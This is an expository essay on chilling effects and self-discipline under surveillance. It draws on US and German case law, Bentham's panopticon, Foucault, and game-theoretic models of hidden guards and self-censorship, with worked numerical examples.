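# Self-discipline and chilling effects under surveillance

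## What a chilling effect is, and the steps from being watched to holding back

A chilling effect occurs when people refrain from lawful acts because they fear what may happen if someone sees them. Suppose a woman reads a news story about a nerve agent and wants to know how it affects the body. She starts typing the question into a search engine, then wonders who keeps a record of such searches and closes the page, even though the search is legal and nobody has told her to stop.

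People who are watched may hold back even if they don't fear arrest. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *A Roadmap for Confronting the Chilling Effects of Censorship*, the legal scholar Jonathon Penney described readers who avoid sensitive material because it might put them on a list or because the record might leak. Tracking by companies may also make people hold back. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2014), a Dutch doctoral thesis on advertising based on people's browsing, gives medical information and political reading as examples of what people may hesitate to look up once they suspect they are being tracked.

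The idea of a chilling effect comes from American free-speech law. Researchers have since applied it to state surveillance, advertising, social media and policing, and they disagree about how large the effect is and how long it lasts.

### The terms

Observation means that a person, an organisation or a machine collects information about what someone does. Awareness of observation is someone's belief that they are being observed, which can be wrong in either direction. A chilling effect depends on this belief, so a dummy camera can chill people who walk past it, while a secret wiretap has no chilling effect until people hear about it.

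Self-censorship means holding back or softening what one says, writes, reads or asks without being ordered to. People censor themselves for many reasons, such as tact, so self-censorship is not always a chilling effect. Chilling effects also include other behavior, since fear can keep people from attending a meeting or trying a new method at work.

Deterrence is a wider category than chilling and covers any act, lawful or not, that people give up for fear of the consequences. Most watchers want to deter harmful acts, as when a shopkeeper films the aisles to discourage theft. Schauer's (1978) *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment*, which legal scholars still treat as the leading account, calls this deterrence benign and reserves "invidious" for the chilling of protected activity. Logging searches can deter a would-be poisoner and also chill the woman with the half-typed question, and counting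 the searches that disappear does not show which happened. Scholars of chilling effects sometimes fail to separate the two. Penney's (2022) *Understanding Chilling Effects*, for example, lists among its studies of chill one by Elizabeth Stoycheff and colleagues (2019), which found that online government surveillance weakened people's intentions to commit illegal acts. In Schauer's terms, that is benign deterrence.

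Substitution means doing the same act through a channel that the person believes nobody is watching. The woman might ask a friend who is a doctor, or borrow a library book. Penney also cites researchers who found that use of DuckDuckGo, a search engine with stronger privacy protection than Google, rose after Edward Snowden's June 2013 disclosures about surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA). The researchers took the increase as a sign of chill on the more popular engines, but it may equally show that people moved some searches to DuckDuckGo instead of giving them up.

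Conformity and self-discipline are related to fear but distinct from it. Conformity means moving one's behaviour towards what one thinks the audience expects. Penney bases his theory of chilling effects on conformity, because being watched leads people both to fall silent and to say what they think will be acceptable. Self-discipline means applying the watcher's standard to oneself, even when nobody is watching. Its classic image is the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a guard can see any inmate at any time but inmates can't tell when they are being watched.

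### From observation to loss

Surveillance leads people to hold back through several steps, any of which can fail. A person learns about the surveillance. She estimates how likely anyone is to notice her and what would happen if they did. She then gives up what she planned to do, disguises it (for example, with a vaguer search or a softer sentence), or does it elsewhere. When many people do this, the losses add up across a society.

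Many people never learn that they are being watched. Penney cites behavioural research by Paul Robinson and John Darley, who concluded that people rarely know the criminal law, even where legislators wrote the rules to influence their conduct. If people rarely know published statutes, they should know even less about a surveillance program that officials keep quiet about. People also form false beliefs about surveillance. West Germany's plan for a 1983 census alarmed many law-abiding citizens. The Federal Constitutional Court, in its *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* (1983), attributed this partly to widespread misconceptions about the survey's scope and purposes, and added that only experts could now fully understand what data processing made possible. The size of a chilling effect may therefore have little to do with the amount of surveillance.

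The perceived chance of detection may be far from the true one, and someone who puts it near zero has no reason to change their behavior. Neither does someone who expects nothing worse than a better-targeted advertisement. Others make no estimate at all. Penney points to a large body of psychological experiments in which people did not weigh costs and benefits as deterrence theory assumes, and to a review of many studies that put the effects of deterrence at "modest to negligible". If the threat of prison deters people so little, a small chance of being put on a list should hardly deter them. But if people hold back out of habit or deference rather than calculation, a low chance of detection will not reassure them.

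A person may also judge the risk to be real and go ahead because the act matters more to her. A patient with a frightening symptom, for example, will probably search for it no matter who records the search. If she does change her behavior, her loss depends on what she does instead. She loses everything the search would have given her if she drops it, and only part if she disguises it, though she often gets a worse answer. She may lose almost nothing if she can get the information another way, such as from a library or a friend who is a doctor, but a library visit takes longer than a search and not everyone has such a friend.

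The losses can be small. A reader who closes a window loses a few minutes of curious reading, and society loses very little if she returns to her old habits within weeks or if others ask the question in her place. The losses are larger when few people can act, as when an official knows of wrongdoing in her own department, or when the benefit goes mostly to others. A speaker bears all the risk of speaking but gets only part of the benefit, so a small fear can suppress speech that is very valuable to listeners. *Chill* (Chemerinsky and Chemerinsky, 2026) uses this social benefit to explain why concern about chill in American constitutional law is almost entirely limited to speech.

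### How courts came to the idea

The constitutional lawyer Paul Freund used the phrase "chilling effect" in a 1951 law review article, and the metaphor entered the US Supreme Court's case law a year later, in *Wieman v. Updegraff* (1952). Oklahoma required all state employees to swear, among other things, that in the past five years they had not belonged to any organisation on the US Attorney General's list of communist fronts and subversive groups. Several staff members at the state agricultural college did not take the oath, and a taxpayer sued to stop their pay. The Court struck down the oath because it treated people who had joined a group without knowing what it was the same as people who had known. In a concurring opinion, Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that such pressure on teachers had "an unmistakable tendency to chill that free play of the spirit" on which their work depends.

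Justice William Brennan explained how a chilling effect works in New York Times v. Sullivan (1964). Alabama's libel law required critics of officials to guarantee the truth of every factual claim or risk almost unlimited damages. Brennan reasoned that critics would "steer far wider of the unlawful zone" and hold back even true statements, because they might fail to prove them in court or lack the money to try.

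Schauer developed such remarks into a theory based on the risk of legal error. Statutes are vague, courts make mistakes, and a defence costs money even when it succeeds. A rational person who knows her conduct is lawful must therefore still allow for the chance that a court will decide otherwise, and the greater her doubt, the more lawful conduct she gives up. The woman at the search page is in the same position, with an analyst or an algorithm in place of the judge. She knows why she is asking about nerve agents, but she cannot be sure that whoever reads the log will guess the reason correctly.

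Surveillance fits this theory awkwardly, because watching alone punishes nobody. After the US government sent troops to Detroit and other cities during the disorders of 1967 and 1968, Army Intelligence began collecting information on public activities that it thought might lead to unrest. Most of the information came from the news media and other publications, but some came from agents who attended public meetings and noted the sponsors, the speakers and the size of the crowd. The Army stored the reports in a computer data bank at Fort Holabird, Maryland. Protesters against the Vietnam War sued, claiming that the system chilled their speech. The U.S. Supreme Court dismissed the case by five votes to four in *Laird v. Tatum* (1972). As Shapiro (1986) summarises the majority's view, the protesters had shown only a fear that the Army might one day misuse the information. Chief Justice Warren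 Burger wrote that a "subjective" chill was "not an adequate substitute for a claim of specific present objective harm".

The justices were deciding who may sue, not whether anyone had kept quiet. They applied the same rule in Clapper v. Amnesty International (2013), against lawyers, journalists and businesspeople who feared that the government would intercept their communications with people abroad. The plaintiffs could not show that it had done so or was likely to. Chemerinsky and Chemerinsky object that nobody could show this, since the NSA does not tell people whom it listens to. They want courts to accept a claim of chill as sufficient injury. They also accuse the Supreme Court of inconsistency because it has never settled on a test for chill, though by their rough count the word appears in 110 of the 839 decisions that mention speech and the First Amendment. Karst (1986), in *Chilling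 Effect*, described a related difficulty, that people who stay silent out of fear never face prosecution and so cannot themselves challenge the law that silenced them.

The German judges were more willing to hear such a complaint. The 1983 Census Act required residents to answer questions about their households, work and housing. It also allowed officials to check some of the answers against the civil registers and to pass individual data, without names, to other authorities. The Federal Constitutional Court heard the complaints before any official had demanded answers from the people who brought them. It upheld the questions, subject to added safeguards, but struck down the register check and most of the transfers. It also recognised a right to "informational self-determination", meaning that individuals may in principle decide how others use their personal data. The testing company TÜV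 NORD paraphrases the reasoning: people who cannot tell who knows what about them will behave more cautiously, which limits their freedom and weakens democracy. According to the blog Data protection for everyone (2023), the authorities cancelled the 1983 census and held it in 1987 with new guarantees.

The two cases are not quite parallel, since German residents had a legal duty to answer and the American protesters faced no demand. Even so, the German court treated caution as a harm in itself, while the majority in Laird required some further injury.

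### Looking for acts that did not happen

Researchers face a difficulty like Karst's, because a search that nobody made leaves no record. They have approached it through natural experiments, self-reports and controlled experiments.

A natural experiment is a comparison made possible by an event that researchers did not arrange, such as the disclosure of a surveillance program. An interrupted time series fits one trend to the period before the event and another to the period after, then measures the jump and the change in slope. Difference-in-differences compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one over the same period. Such studies record what large numbers of people did without asking them, and Penney told Hendrix that traffic data from Google and Wikipedia had let researchers document the scale of chilling effects as they could not before. The main weakness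 is that the event never happens in isolation. News of a surveillance scandal makes people curious about its subject, and other stories break in the same month. Page-view totals also do not show why a reader stayed away or whether she read the same thing somewhere else.

Researchers can use surveys and interviews to learn about people's motives, but they have to ask what people would have said or read if nobody had been watching, and few people can answer that reliably. Some may exaggerate to protest against the surveillance, and the most frightened may not answer at all.

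In a controlled experiment, researchers lead some participants, chosen at random, to believe that someone is watching them, and compare them with the rest. Any difference too large to be chance should then come from that belief. Researchers have used this approach since at least 1980, when Gregory White and Philip Zimbardo published a study of how surveillance, and the mere threat of it, affected the opinions people expressed about marijuana. The setting limits these experiments because the stakes are usually small and the session is short. Participants who know they are in a study also know that somebody is observing them, so even the comparison group is not really unwatched.

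David Sklansky, a law professor, found little empirical evidence in 2014 that surveillance chills anyone. Penney replies with a long list of studies and argues that the debate has moved on from whether chilling effects exist to how they work. Several of those studies appeared after Sklansky wrote, and together they make it hard to claim that chilling effects never occur. But the list includes only studies that found an effect, so it cannot show how often researchers looked for one and found nothing.

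### A watcher that seldom acts

Most of this evidence concerns governments, employers and internet companies. A backstop superintelligence would be a more extreme watcher. It is a hypothetical AI, far more capable than humans, that leaves people alone except to prevent specified catastrophes, such as the release of an engineered plague. It would have to observe widely in order to intervene rarely, because dangerous projects are few and their early stages look like ordinary reading, purchases and laboratory work. If it saw nearly everything, it could wait and stop only the dangerous projects. Otherwise it would either miss them or have to rely on bans over whole fields of activity, which interfere with everyone who works in those fields. No one has lived under such a system, so any account of what people would give up under it is inferred from how they respond to human watchers.

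The argument for wide observation has a small precedent in Laird. The Army wanted its files so that troops arriving in an unfamiliar city could restore order with minimal force. The appeals court accepted that need, writing that "no logical argument can be made for compelling the military to use blind force". It also ruled that the protesters' claim of chill deserved a hearing, but the Supreme Court reversed the decision.

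## How an unseen watcher makes people police themselves

The panopticon began in a factory on Potemkin's estates at Krichev, near the Polish border, where Samuel Bentham was trying out ways of inspecting workers in the 1780s. His elder brother Jeremy, the English philosopher and legal reformer, thought the method would suit prisons and described it in a series of letters home in 1787. According to The Fortnightly Review, Jeremy asked his father and a friend to prepare the letters for publication, but both thought the scheme needed more work, and it was not published until 1791.

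Bentham argues in *Panopticon* that inmates would behave best if somebody watched each of them constantly. Since that is impossible, the next best thing is for each inmate to always have reason to believe that somebody is watching, and no way of finding out otherwise.

### The inspection-house

Bentham's building is a ring of cells around a central "lodge", where the inspector lives, with an empty space between the cells and the lodge. Each cell has a window in the outer wall and an open iron grating facing the centre, so daylight passes through and shows the prisoner inside. The walls between the cells run a few feet past the gratings, so the prisoners cannot see one another.

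In Bentham's design, blinds hide the inspector by covering the lodge windows up to the height of the prisoners' eyes. Light from the windows on the far side would still show whether anyone was there, so partitions with staggered openings divide the lodge. At night, lamps with reflectors light the cells. A tin speaking tube runs from each cell to the lodge, partly to save the inspector's voice and partly so that prisoners can't tell when the inspector is busy with someone else.

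The drawings showed a building 100 feet across with four storeys of 48 cells each, for 192 prisoners. Each floor of the lodge overlooked two storeys, and an inspector could see half the cells around him without moving. Bentham claimed that one person could inspect more inmates this way than any single house had ever held.

Suppose one inspector is responsible for 200 inmates in separate cells and can attend to only one cell at a time. Even if he never rests, he can watch each inmate for an average of only about seven minutes a day, or 0.5% of the time. But since an inmate can't tell which seven minutes, he must treat all 1,440 minutes of the day as possibly watched. If the inspector sleeps for eight hours, the inmates remain just as cautious, provided that none of them can tell he is asleep.

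The inspector is also more likely to see an offence that takes longer. If he goes round the ring spending five seconds on each cell, he returns to each one about every 17 minutes. He would look in three or four times on a prisoner who spends an hour filing at a bar, but he would have only about a 1% chance of seeing one who takes five seconds to hide a note. Bentham was thinking of the longer jobs when he asked who would begin "a work of hours and days" with no reasonable chance of making even the first move unseen.

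Bentham wanted each prisoner actually watched for as much of the time as possible, because he thought uncertainty about being watched was not enough by itself. Prisoners would try a slight offence, then a larger one if nothing happened, and so learn "the difference between a loose inspection and a strict one". He planned to house the inspector's family in the lodge as well, expecting them to watch the cells for lack of other entertainment. He also suggested ignoring small infractions for a few days, so that prisoners grew bolder, and then presenting them with the whole list. This would give prisoners reason to suspect they had been watched even on days when nothing happened.

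The blinds hid the inspector from the prisoners, giving him what Bentham called "apparent omnipresence." Bentham asked theologians to excuse the phrase, since believers already lived with a God whose attention they could not verify. The inspector was to be watched too. Bentham wanted the prison's doors open to the public, whose curiosity would keep a check on the inspector, and he pointed out that the head keeper could watch his own staff as easily as the inmates.

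### Foucault's argument

The British government finally rejected the scheme in 1813 and paid Bentham compensation. Much of the panopticon's present fame comes from the French philosopher Michel Foucault, whose *Discipline & Punish* (1995; first published in French in 1975) uses it to explain how modern institutions obtain obedience with little force.

Foucault begins with an order from the end of the seventeenth century for towns struck by plague. An official called a syndic locked the residents of each street into their houses. Every day he called them by name to their windows and had to account for anyone who did not appear. The syndics' reports went up to the magistrates. The system kept everyone separate, visible and on record, but only during an emergency and under threat of death.

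In Foucault's account, Bentham's panopticon makes inmates police themselves, cheaply and permanently. A dungeon hides its prisoners in the dark, while the panopticon keeps them in full light. The inmate can always see the outline of the tower but can never check whether anyone is watching, so the power over him is visible but unverifiable. As a result, surveillance is "permanent in its effects, even if it is discontinuous in its action".

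So it hardly matters whether the person in the tower is the director, a member of his family, a servant or a nosy visitor. Because someone may be watching at any moment, the inmate applies the rules to his own conduct. He acts as both guard and prisoner and becomes "the principle of his own subjection", which makes chains and heavy locks unnecessary.

The later part of *Discipline & Punish* extends the scheme to any institution that has to impose a task or a form of behaviour on many people. A teacher can compare pupils who have no chance to copy. A manager can time each worker and calculate his wages, and a doctor can tell one patient's symptoms from another's. Foucault argues that such discipline spread through Europe in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries and that its purpose changed. Armies first used it to prevent looting and desertion, then to coordinate soldiers and increase their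 firepower. Workshops went from preventing theft to raising speed and output.

Discipline also spread beyond schools and hospitals. If a pupil at a French charity school behaved badly or stayed away, the school could use this as a pretext to question the neighbours, and then to ask the parents about their prayers, their catechism and how many beds they had. After a fire destroyed the Hôtel-Dieu hospital in 1772, reformers called for smaller hospitals that would also collect information on the health of their districts.

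These examples show that institutions adopted techniques of observation, and what their founders hoped to gain. They are weaker evidence about the people observed, because much of the material consists of regulations, proposals and prospectuses. A rule that pupils must sit in silence doesn't show whether they did, let alone whether they came to value silence.

### Caution and self-discipline

The claim that people behave cautiously while they suspect they are being watched is easily confused with the claim that they develop self-discipline and keep to the watcher's standard after the watcher has gone.

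Foucault's wording allows both readings, that surveillance makes people cautious and that it changes them from within. He describes someone who is exposed to view "and who knows it", and caution requires that knowledge. He does not discuss what happens to the inmate after release, yet he calls the effects profound and permanent. In *The Inverted Eye*, an article in *Foucault Studies*, Gehring objects that readers took the chapter too much as a theory of the subject, meaning of how power forms a person from within, when Foucault was analysing a political technology. Bentham also combined the two ideas. He promised "morals reformed" in his preface, but the mechanism he described was a prisoner's rough calculation of his chances.

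The difference matters when surveillance ends. If the woman who wanted to know about nerve agents closed the page out of caution, she will probably search once she trusts that nobody keeps a record. If she has come to feel that decent people don't look up such things, she will not search even after a new privacy law passes.

The most direct way to tell self-discipline from caution is to end the surveillance, convince people that it has ended, and keep measuring their behavior anonymously. If people soon resume the searches or remarks they had avoided, they were being cautious. If they still avoid them years later, self-discipline becomes more likely, although they may also distrust the announcement, fear the old files, or have lost the friends they used to talk to. The closest real case is East Germany after the fall of its secret police.

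Researchers can find evidence of whether people are cautious or self-disciplined even while the surveillance continues. A cautious person who gets a private channel will use it, while a self-disciplined person won't. The rise in DuckDuckGo searches after June 2013 therefore suggests caution, at least among those who switched. Caution should also vary with the perceived chance of detection, whereas an internalised standard should hold steady. Short laboratory experiments can detect caution but are poorly suited to finding self-discipline, since an hour in front of a camera is unlikely to give anyone a new standard.

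A present-day example is online exam proctoring, in which a proctor or a program watches students through their webcams. *Surveillance and Disability in Online Proctored Exams* (2025) likens this to the panopticon because students can't tell whether a proctor is watching and can't watch back. It also reports inconclusive evidence on whether proctoring prevents cheating any better than a placebo would, and questions whether schools can justify the surveillance on that basis.

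Bentham's blinds relied on a placebo effect, so the finding does little to undermine his design. But it weakens the case for recording students, because a dummy camera might work as well, at least until the students found out it was fake. To test for self-discipline, researchers would have to follow the same students into a later unproctored exam.

### A prison with one guard or none

Bentham believed that prisoners who could neither see the guards nor talk to one another would never manage to revolt. *How Jeremy Bentham would defend against coordinated attacks*, by the economists Jann and Schottmüller (2015), tests this with a model from game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on other people's decisions, and finds that Bentham was right for large prisons. The result may seem surprising, because rational prisoners should be able to work out that a warden whom nobody can see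 has every reason to save money on guards.

In the model, a warden decides how many guards to pay for, and then each prisoner decides whether to revolt. The rebels escape if they outnumber the guards and are punished if they don't. Prisoners who stay in their cells gain and lose nothing. The warden would rather pay for one guard per prisoner than have a breakout.

A warden with 200 prisoners who can agree on a plan needs 200 guards to be sure of preventing a breakout. If he separates the prisoners, he needs fewer, even if they can see how many guards there are, because each prisoner must worry that the others will lose their nerve and leave him to revolt alone. The number of guards still has to grow in proportion to the number of prisoners.

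Hiding the guards as well changes the result. In a large prison, the only equilibrium, meaning a situation in which nobody would gain by changing his own plan, is one where the warden chooses at random between one guard and none, and hardly anyone revolts. The warden would hire more guards if prisoners were at all likely to revolt in numbers, but with many guards no one would revolt, so he would dismiss them.

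The model's payoffs also give a rough idea of how often the tower can stand empty. Since the other prisoners almost certainly won't revolt, a lone rebel escapes only when there is no guard. The warden can leave the tower empty up to the point where the expected gain from rebelling equals the expected loss. If failure is nine times as bad as escape is good, that is about 90% of the time. For 200 prisoners, the chance that any of them revolts on a given occasion is roughly one in 200 or less.

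In the model, every prisoner still wants to leave, and caution alone keeps almost perfect order. Order in an institution is therefore not evidence that its inmates have adopted its rules. Jann and Schottmüller also infer that enforcement becomes much more expensive once people learn the true level of surveillance, so they think whistleblowers might threaten it. That holds when a leak shows that the tower is often empty, but a leak that shows more watching than people had assumed should make them more cautious.

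The result depends on the need for accomplices. A person reading alone about nerve agents needs none, so isolation does not deter her further. Joining a demonstration is much closer to the prisoners' problem, because nobody wants to be the only one who turns up. The model therefore suggests that hidden surveillance may suppress collective acts, including lawful ones, with fewer resources than it needs to suppress solitary acts, though Jann and Schottmüller analyse revolts and currency attacks, not peaceful protest.

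Their game is also played only once, whereas real watchers meet the same people repeatedly. Inspection games are a related family of models in which an inspector can check only some of the time on someone tempted to break a rule. In *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), the inspector's best plan is to inspect at random. The odds of inspection depend only on how many periods and inspections remain, not on whether an earlier violation went unseen, which the inspector would not normally know.

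*Inspection games with long-run inspectors* (Andreozzi, 2010) models one far-sighted inspector facing a series of short-sighted potential offenders. The inspector does as well as if he could commit to a fixed rate of inspection. Bentham's worry about prisoners who test the inspector also describes a repeated game. Over time people learn something about how often a watcher looks, so a watcher who rarely looks cannot rely on their ignorance forever.

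### Friction and resistance

Bentham never had to show that his prison worked, and he was already changing the design before the letters were published. According to the section headings of his postscript in *The Works of Jeremy Bentham, vol. 4*, he replaced single cells with double ones and omitted the projecting walls, which he moved into the cells. He also proposed gagging prisoners who made persistent noise, although he expected the threat to be enough.

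*Discipline & Punish* answers the objection that real prisons are noisier and more corrupt than the panopticon's design. Foucault presents the design as "the diagram of a mechanism of power reduced to its ideal form", with resistance and friction left out on purpose. This is a fair defence of the book as an account of what reformers were aiming at. But it greatly weakens the book as a prediction of how people behave, because no riot or smuggled file could count as evidence against it.

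The sociologist Roy Boyne (2000) lists the panopticon's failure to produce reliably docile subjects among the arguments against it, but would keep it as an ideal type, a simplified model to compare with real cases. Used this way, it gives three conditions to check: people must know about the watcher, be unable to tell when it is looking, and expect something unpleasant if it sees them. Bentham's prisoner, who could see the lodge whenever he looked up, met all three, but someone who installed an app years ago and has forgotten what it records meets none of them.

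*Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest, 2025) models an authority facing people who differ in how much they want to dissent and how bold they are. In the model, an authority that tolerates no dissent, detects all of it and credibly threatens severe enough punishment can silence everyone without punishing anyone. This is close to Foucault's idea of a perfect power that never needs to be exercised.

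But few authorities could impose such a policy overnight, so the researchers also simulated one that adjusts its rules by trial and error. In one run with 100,000 people, the authority first found that punishing the majority took too many resources, and it relaxed its rules until it allowed all dissent. It then tightened them little by little while increasing surveillance and penalties, and the most outspoken people gave up a little dissent at a time to stay within the limits. Whether and how fast an authority can suppress dissent this way depends on how much punishment people will endure early on. The simulation shows how such a strategy could work, but it doesn't measure real behavior. Like Jann and Schottmüller's prisoners, its people only calculate their best response, so they would speak up again as soon as the authority relaxed.

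### Scattered data and many watchers

Sociologists of surveillance object, more basically, that the tower no longer resembles what it is supposed to explain. *The surveillant assemblage* (Haggerty and Ericson, 2000) describes separate systems that have begun to converge. These systems detach information about people from the places where they live and act, break it into streams and reassemble it into "data doubles", profiles that officials or companies can examine and act on. No single inspector sees everyone from a centre, and the watchers look at records instead of people in cells.

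Online advertising fits this description well. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes many kinds of firms that combine, analyse and auction information about internet users in almost real time, tracking hundreds of millions of people without their knowledge or consent. *On the undecidability of the Panopticon detection problem* (2021), a computer science paper, notes that all of Bentham's inmates know that the tower exists and what it is for, while modern surveillance is often covert and hard to detect.

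Scattered surveillance is unverifiable, but it lacks the visibility that Foucault's argument also required. A company may still use an unsuspecting person's profile to refuse her a loan or show her a higher price, so the harm may come mostly from what others do with the data. Scattering may make matters worse for people who do learn of the surveillance, since they have no single place to avoid.

The Norwegian sociologist Thomas Mathiesen raised a different objection in *The Viewer Society* (1997). He accepts that modern institutions let the few watch the many, but argues that the mass media grew up over the same period and let the many watch the few, an arrangement he calls the synopticon. The New York Sun, founded in 1833, grew from a circulation of 3,000 to 30,000 in about five years, and film, radio and television followed. Mathiesen finds it puzzling that Foucault, writing in 1975, never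 mentions television.

Mathiesen goes on to claim that the media, not surveillance, produce people who control themselves. If he is right, researchers who find a well-disciplined population under heavy surveillance could mistakenly credit the cameras with an effect of television. But his evidence is largely that surveillance and the mass media grew together, which cannot show which of them shaped people's standards. Doyle (2011) argues in *Revisiting the synopticon* that Mathiesen's view of the media is too top-down because it neglects resistance, the internet, and the different ways audiences interpret what they see.

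The political scientist Ivan Manokha argues for keeping the panopticon as a concept. In *Surveillance, panopticism, and self-discipline in the digital age* (Manokha, 2018), he says scholars have read it mainly as an image of some people dominating others and have neglected Foucault's later work on "technologies of the self", the ways people act on themselves. On his reading, people may restrain themselves without coercion wherever some authority defines what is normal. He thinks digital technology makes the term "panoptic" fit today's Western societies even better than those of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries.

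As support, Manokha cites research on chilling effects, especially after Snowden's disclosures. The disclosures made a largely hidden system visible, which restored one of Foucault's conditions. But people who avoid a search because they believe the NSA is recording it are acting like Bentham's calculating prisoner. To show that they had adopted a new standard, researchers would have to find that they still avoided the search after they stopped believing anyone was watching.

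## Weighing the chance of being noticed

A cautious person, like Bentham's calculating prisoner, weighs what an act is worth against what it may cost if someone sees it. The woman with the half-typed question about nerve agents can make the same comparison. She goes ahead if

b > p(fL + s)

Here b is the benefit she expects from the search, and p is the perceived chance of detection. The letter f is her estimate of the chance that whoever sees her innocent search will hold it against her, and L is what she would lose if they did. The last term, s, is the discomfort of being seen at all, even by someone who sees nothing wrong with the search.

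Suppose the answer is worth $100 to her and she doesn't mind being seen, so s is zero. She thinks an observer would have a 2% chance of misreading the search, which would cost her $50,000, perhaps because she would lose her job. Being seen costs her $1,000 on average. If she puts the chance of detection at 5%, the expected cost is $50 and she searches. If she is certain of being seen, the expected cost is $1,000 and she closes the page. She breaks even at a 10% chance of detection.

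When certain of being observed, she would search only if she thought f was below 0.002, or one in 500. A watcher who sees everything will therefore deter her unless she believes that it misjudges people at most a tenth as often as she had assumed. This is possible, because a watcher who sees more may also judge better. Someone who knew that she was writing a crime novel would probably not take her for a poisoner.

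Better judgement doesn't reduce s, though. If being seen bothers her as much as losing $150 would, she won't search when she is certain to be observed, even if f is zero. If a watcher saw nearly everything, as a backstop superintelligence would, her decision would depend mainly on f, L and s.

The rule also treats a 2% chance of losing $50,000 as no worse than a sure loss of $1,000. Many people would pay more than $1,000 to avoid the risk of a ruinous loss, so they would give up more activities than the rule implies.

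### Which acts go first

At a given level of surveillance, the right-hand side of the rule works as a price. With the figures above, a search is priced at $50 when the perceived chance of detection is 5%, and at $200 when it is 20%. People drop any activity that is worth less to them than its price.

The expected cost of being noticed doesn't depend on what the act is worth to anyone else. Suppose a nurse vaguely suspects that too many patients are dying on her ward and considers checking the figures. Satisfying her curiosity is worth $40 to her. Most such hunches are wrong, but if hers is right, checking could save lives. Her colleague wants to look up his own test result, which is worth $5,000 to him and nothing to the public. If being noticed would cost each of them as much as it would cost the woman with the search page, the nurse gives up at a 5% chance of detection, while her colleague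 goes ahead even if he is certain to be noticed.

Early, tentative steps are especially vulnerable to chilling effects, because each is worth little until one leads somewhere. The legal scholar Julie Cohen, whom Penney quotes, similarly predicted that monitoring every false start will, "at the margin, incline choices toward the bland and the mainstream".

Economists of law have reasoned about vague laws much as Schauer did, and Penney cites Isaac Ehrlich and Richard Posner (1974) and John Calfee and Richard Craswell (1984). Kaplow (2011), in *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior*, models a trade-off for courts, in which accepting weaker evidence deters more harmful acts but also chills more desirable ones. As in Schauer's theory, the chill comes from the prospect of mistaken punishment, which *On the Optimal Burden of Proof* also models.

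The rule can be used to estimate the size of the trade-off. Suppose that everyone expects to be seen and that the loss is again $50,000. Under a strict standard of proof, a would-be poisoner faces a 15% chance of punishment and an innocent reader a 0.1% chance, so their expected costs are $7,500 and $50. A laxer standard might raise the chances to 30% and 2%, and the costs to $15,000 and $1,000. It would deter a poisoner whose plan was worth $10,000 to him, but also a reader whose search was worth $100 to her. Whether the laxer standard is better depends on how many readers there are for each poisoner and on how much their reading is worth to others.

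### A model of dissent

In a model by Daymude and colleagues, an authority learned to silence 100,000 simulated people, each of whom made a similar calculation.

Each person has a desired level of dissent, δ, between 0 for none and 1 for the most possible, and chooses how much of it to express. Three numbers describe the authority. Tolerance, τ, is the level of dissent that it lets pass. Severity, ψ, is the size of the punishment. Surveillance, ν, runs from 0 to 1, and the authority notices an act at level a with probability

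ν + (1 − ν)a

so stronger dissent is easier to spot. With surveillance at 0.3, the authority notices a mild remark at level 0.1 about 37% of the time and dissent at level 1 every time. Finally, each person has a boldness, β, which measures how much she cares about acting as she wishes compared with avoiding punishment.

Under uniform punishment, the authority imposes the same penalty for every act above its tolerance that it notices. A person who wants to go beyond the tolerance then has two options worth considering. She can stop exactly at the tolerance, or she can express everything. Her expected payoff changes in a straight line between the two, so no point in the middle can beat both ends. She expresses everything if

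β(δ − τ) > ψ[ν + (1 − ν)δ]

The left side is what she gains by not holding back, and the right side is the punishment times the chance of detection. This is the rule from the search page with f = 1 and s = 0.

Daymude and colleagues call people compliant if what they want to express is within the tolerance, self-censoring if they express less than they want to, and defiant if what they want to express exceeds the tolerance and they express all of it. The table gives worked examples for four people with a boldness of 3, under an authority with a tolerance of 0.2, a severity of 1.5 and surveillance of 0.3.

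| Desired dissent | Gain from expressing it all | Chance of detection | Expected punishment | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | none needed | no matter | 0 | complies and expresses 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 58% | 0.87 | self-censors and expresses 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 72% | 1.08 | defies and expresses 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 1.8 | 86% | 1.29 | defies and expresses 0.8 |

If the authority now raises surveillance to 1, the expected punishment for any defiance is 1.5. The person at 0.6 falls back to 0.2, while the one at 0.8 still defies. The people who censor themselves are the moderates, who want to dissent but not strongly enough to justify the risk. Nobody defies below a certain boldness, 1.875 in this example.

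Proportional punishment, which grows with the distance above the tolerance, reverses the pattern. Small infractions carry a low chance of detection and a light penalty, so people with modest wishes express them in full, while those with stronger wishes stop at a ceiling. For people with a boldness of 1 facing the same authority, the ceiling is about 0.36, so someone who wants 0.3 expresses all of it, while people who want 0.6 or 0.8 stop at 0.36. Under perfect surveillance, even small infractions are always detected. People whose boldness is at least as great as the severity then express everything, and everyone else retreats to the tolerance.

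The authority in the model never punishes anyone at or below its tolerance, so people who know the rules never give up a permitted act. The model therefore describes self-censorship under a ban, and a chilling effect appears only when people misjudge the ban. The equations cover this case because they still hold when each person works from her own estimates. Someone who thinks the tolerance is 0.1 when it is 0.2 may stop at 0.1 and lose half of what she was free to say.

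### How the authority adapts

In each round, the authority wants to minimize the total dissent, weighted by how much it minds dissent, plus all the punishment it inflicts. Threats add nothing to this sum as long as nobody defies them, so the total silence described earlier also gives the authority its lowest possible sum.

Each round of the authority's trial and error represents days to weeks. In each round, the authority picks one of its three settings at random, changes it slightly, and keeps the change if its total costs do not rise. In the run with 100,000 people, the early relaxation lasted about 250 rounds, or nearly five years if a round lasts a week. Punishment costs peaked around round 750, during the tightening, when the boldest people were still holding out. After that, they too gave in as penalties rose.

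Other populations avoided this outcome. Daymude and colleagues varied average boldness and average desired dissent, and ran each combination 50 times for 10,000 rounds. Timid populations ended up almost silent and almost unpunished. When people were bold enough and had a moderate wish to dissent, the authority almost always ended up tolerating nearly everything. Punishing bold people early on puts a heavy burden on the authority and changes little, so it becomes more tolerant before it reaches the harsh policy. Under proportional punishment, the two outcomes divided at an average boldness of about 1.2, whatever the average wish to dissent.

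The silencing result assumes that the authority can raise penalties without limit and that everyone believes its threats. The model also leaves out people who support the authority. They might report their neighbours, which would make surveillance cheaper.

### The model and its cases

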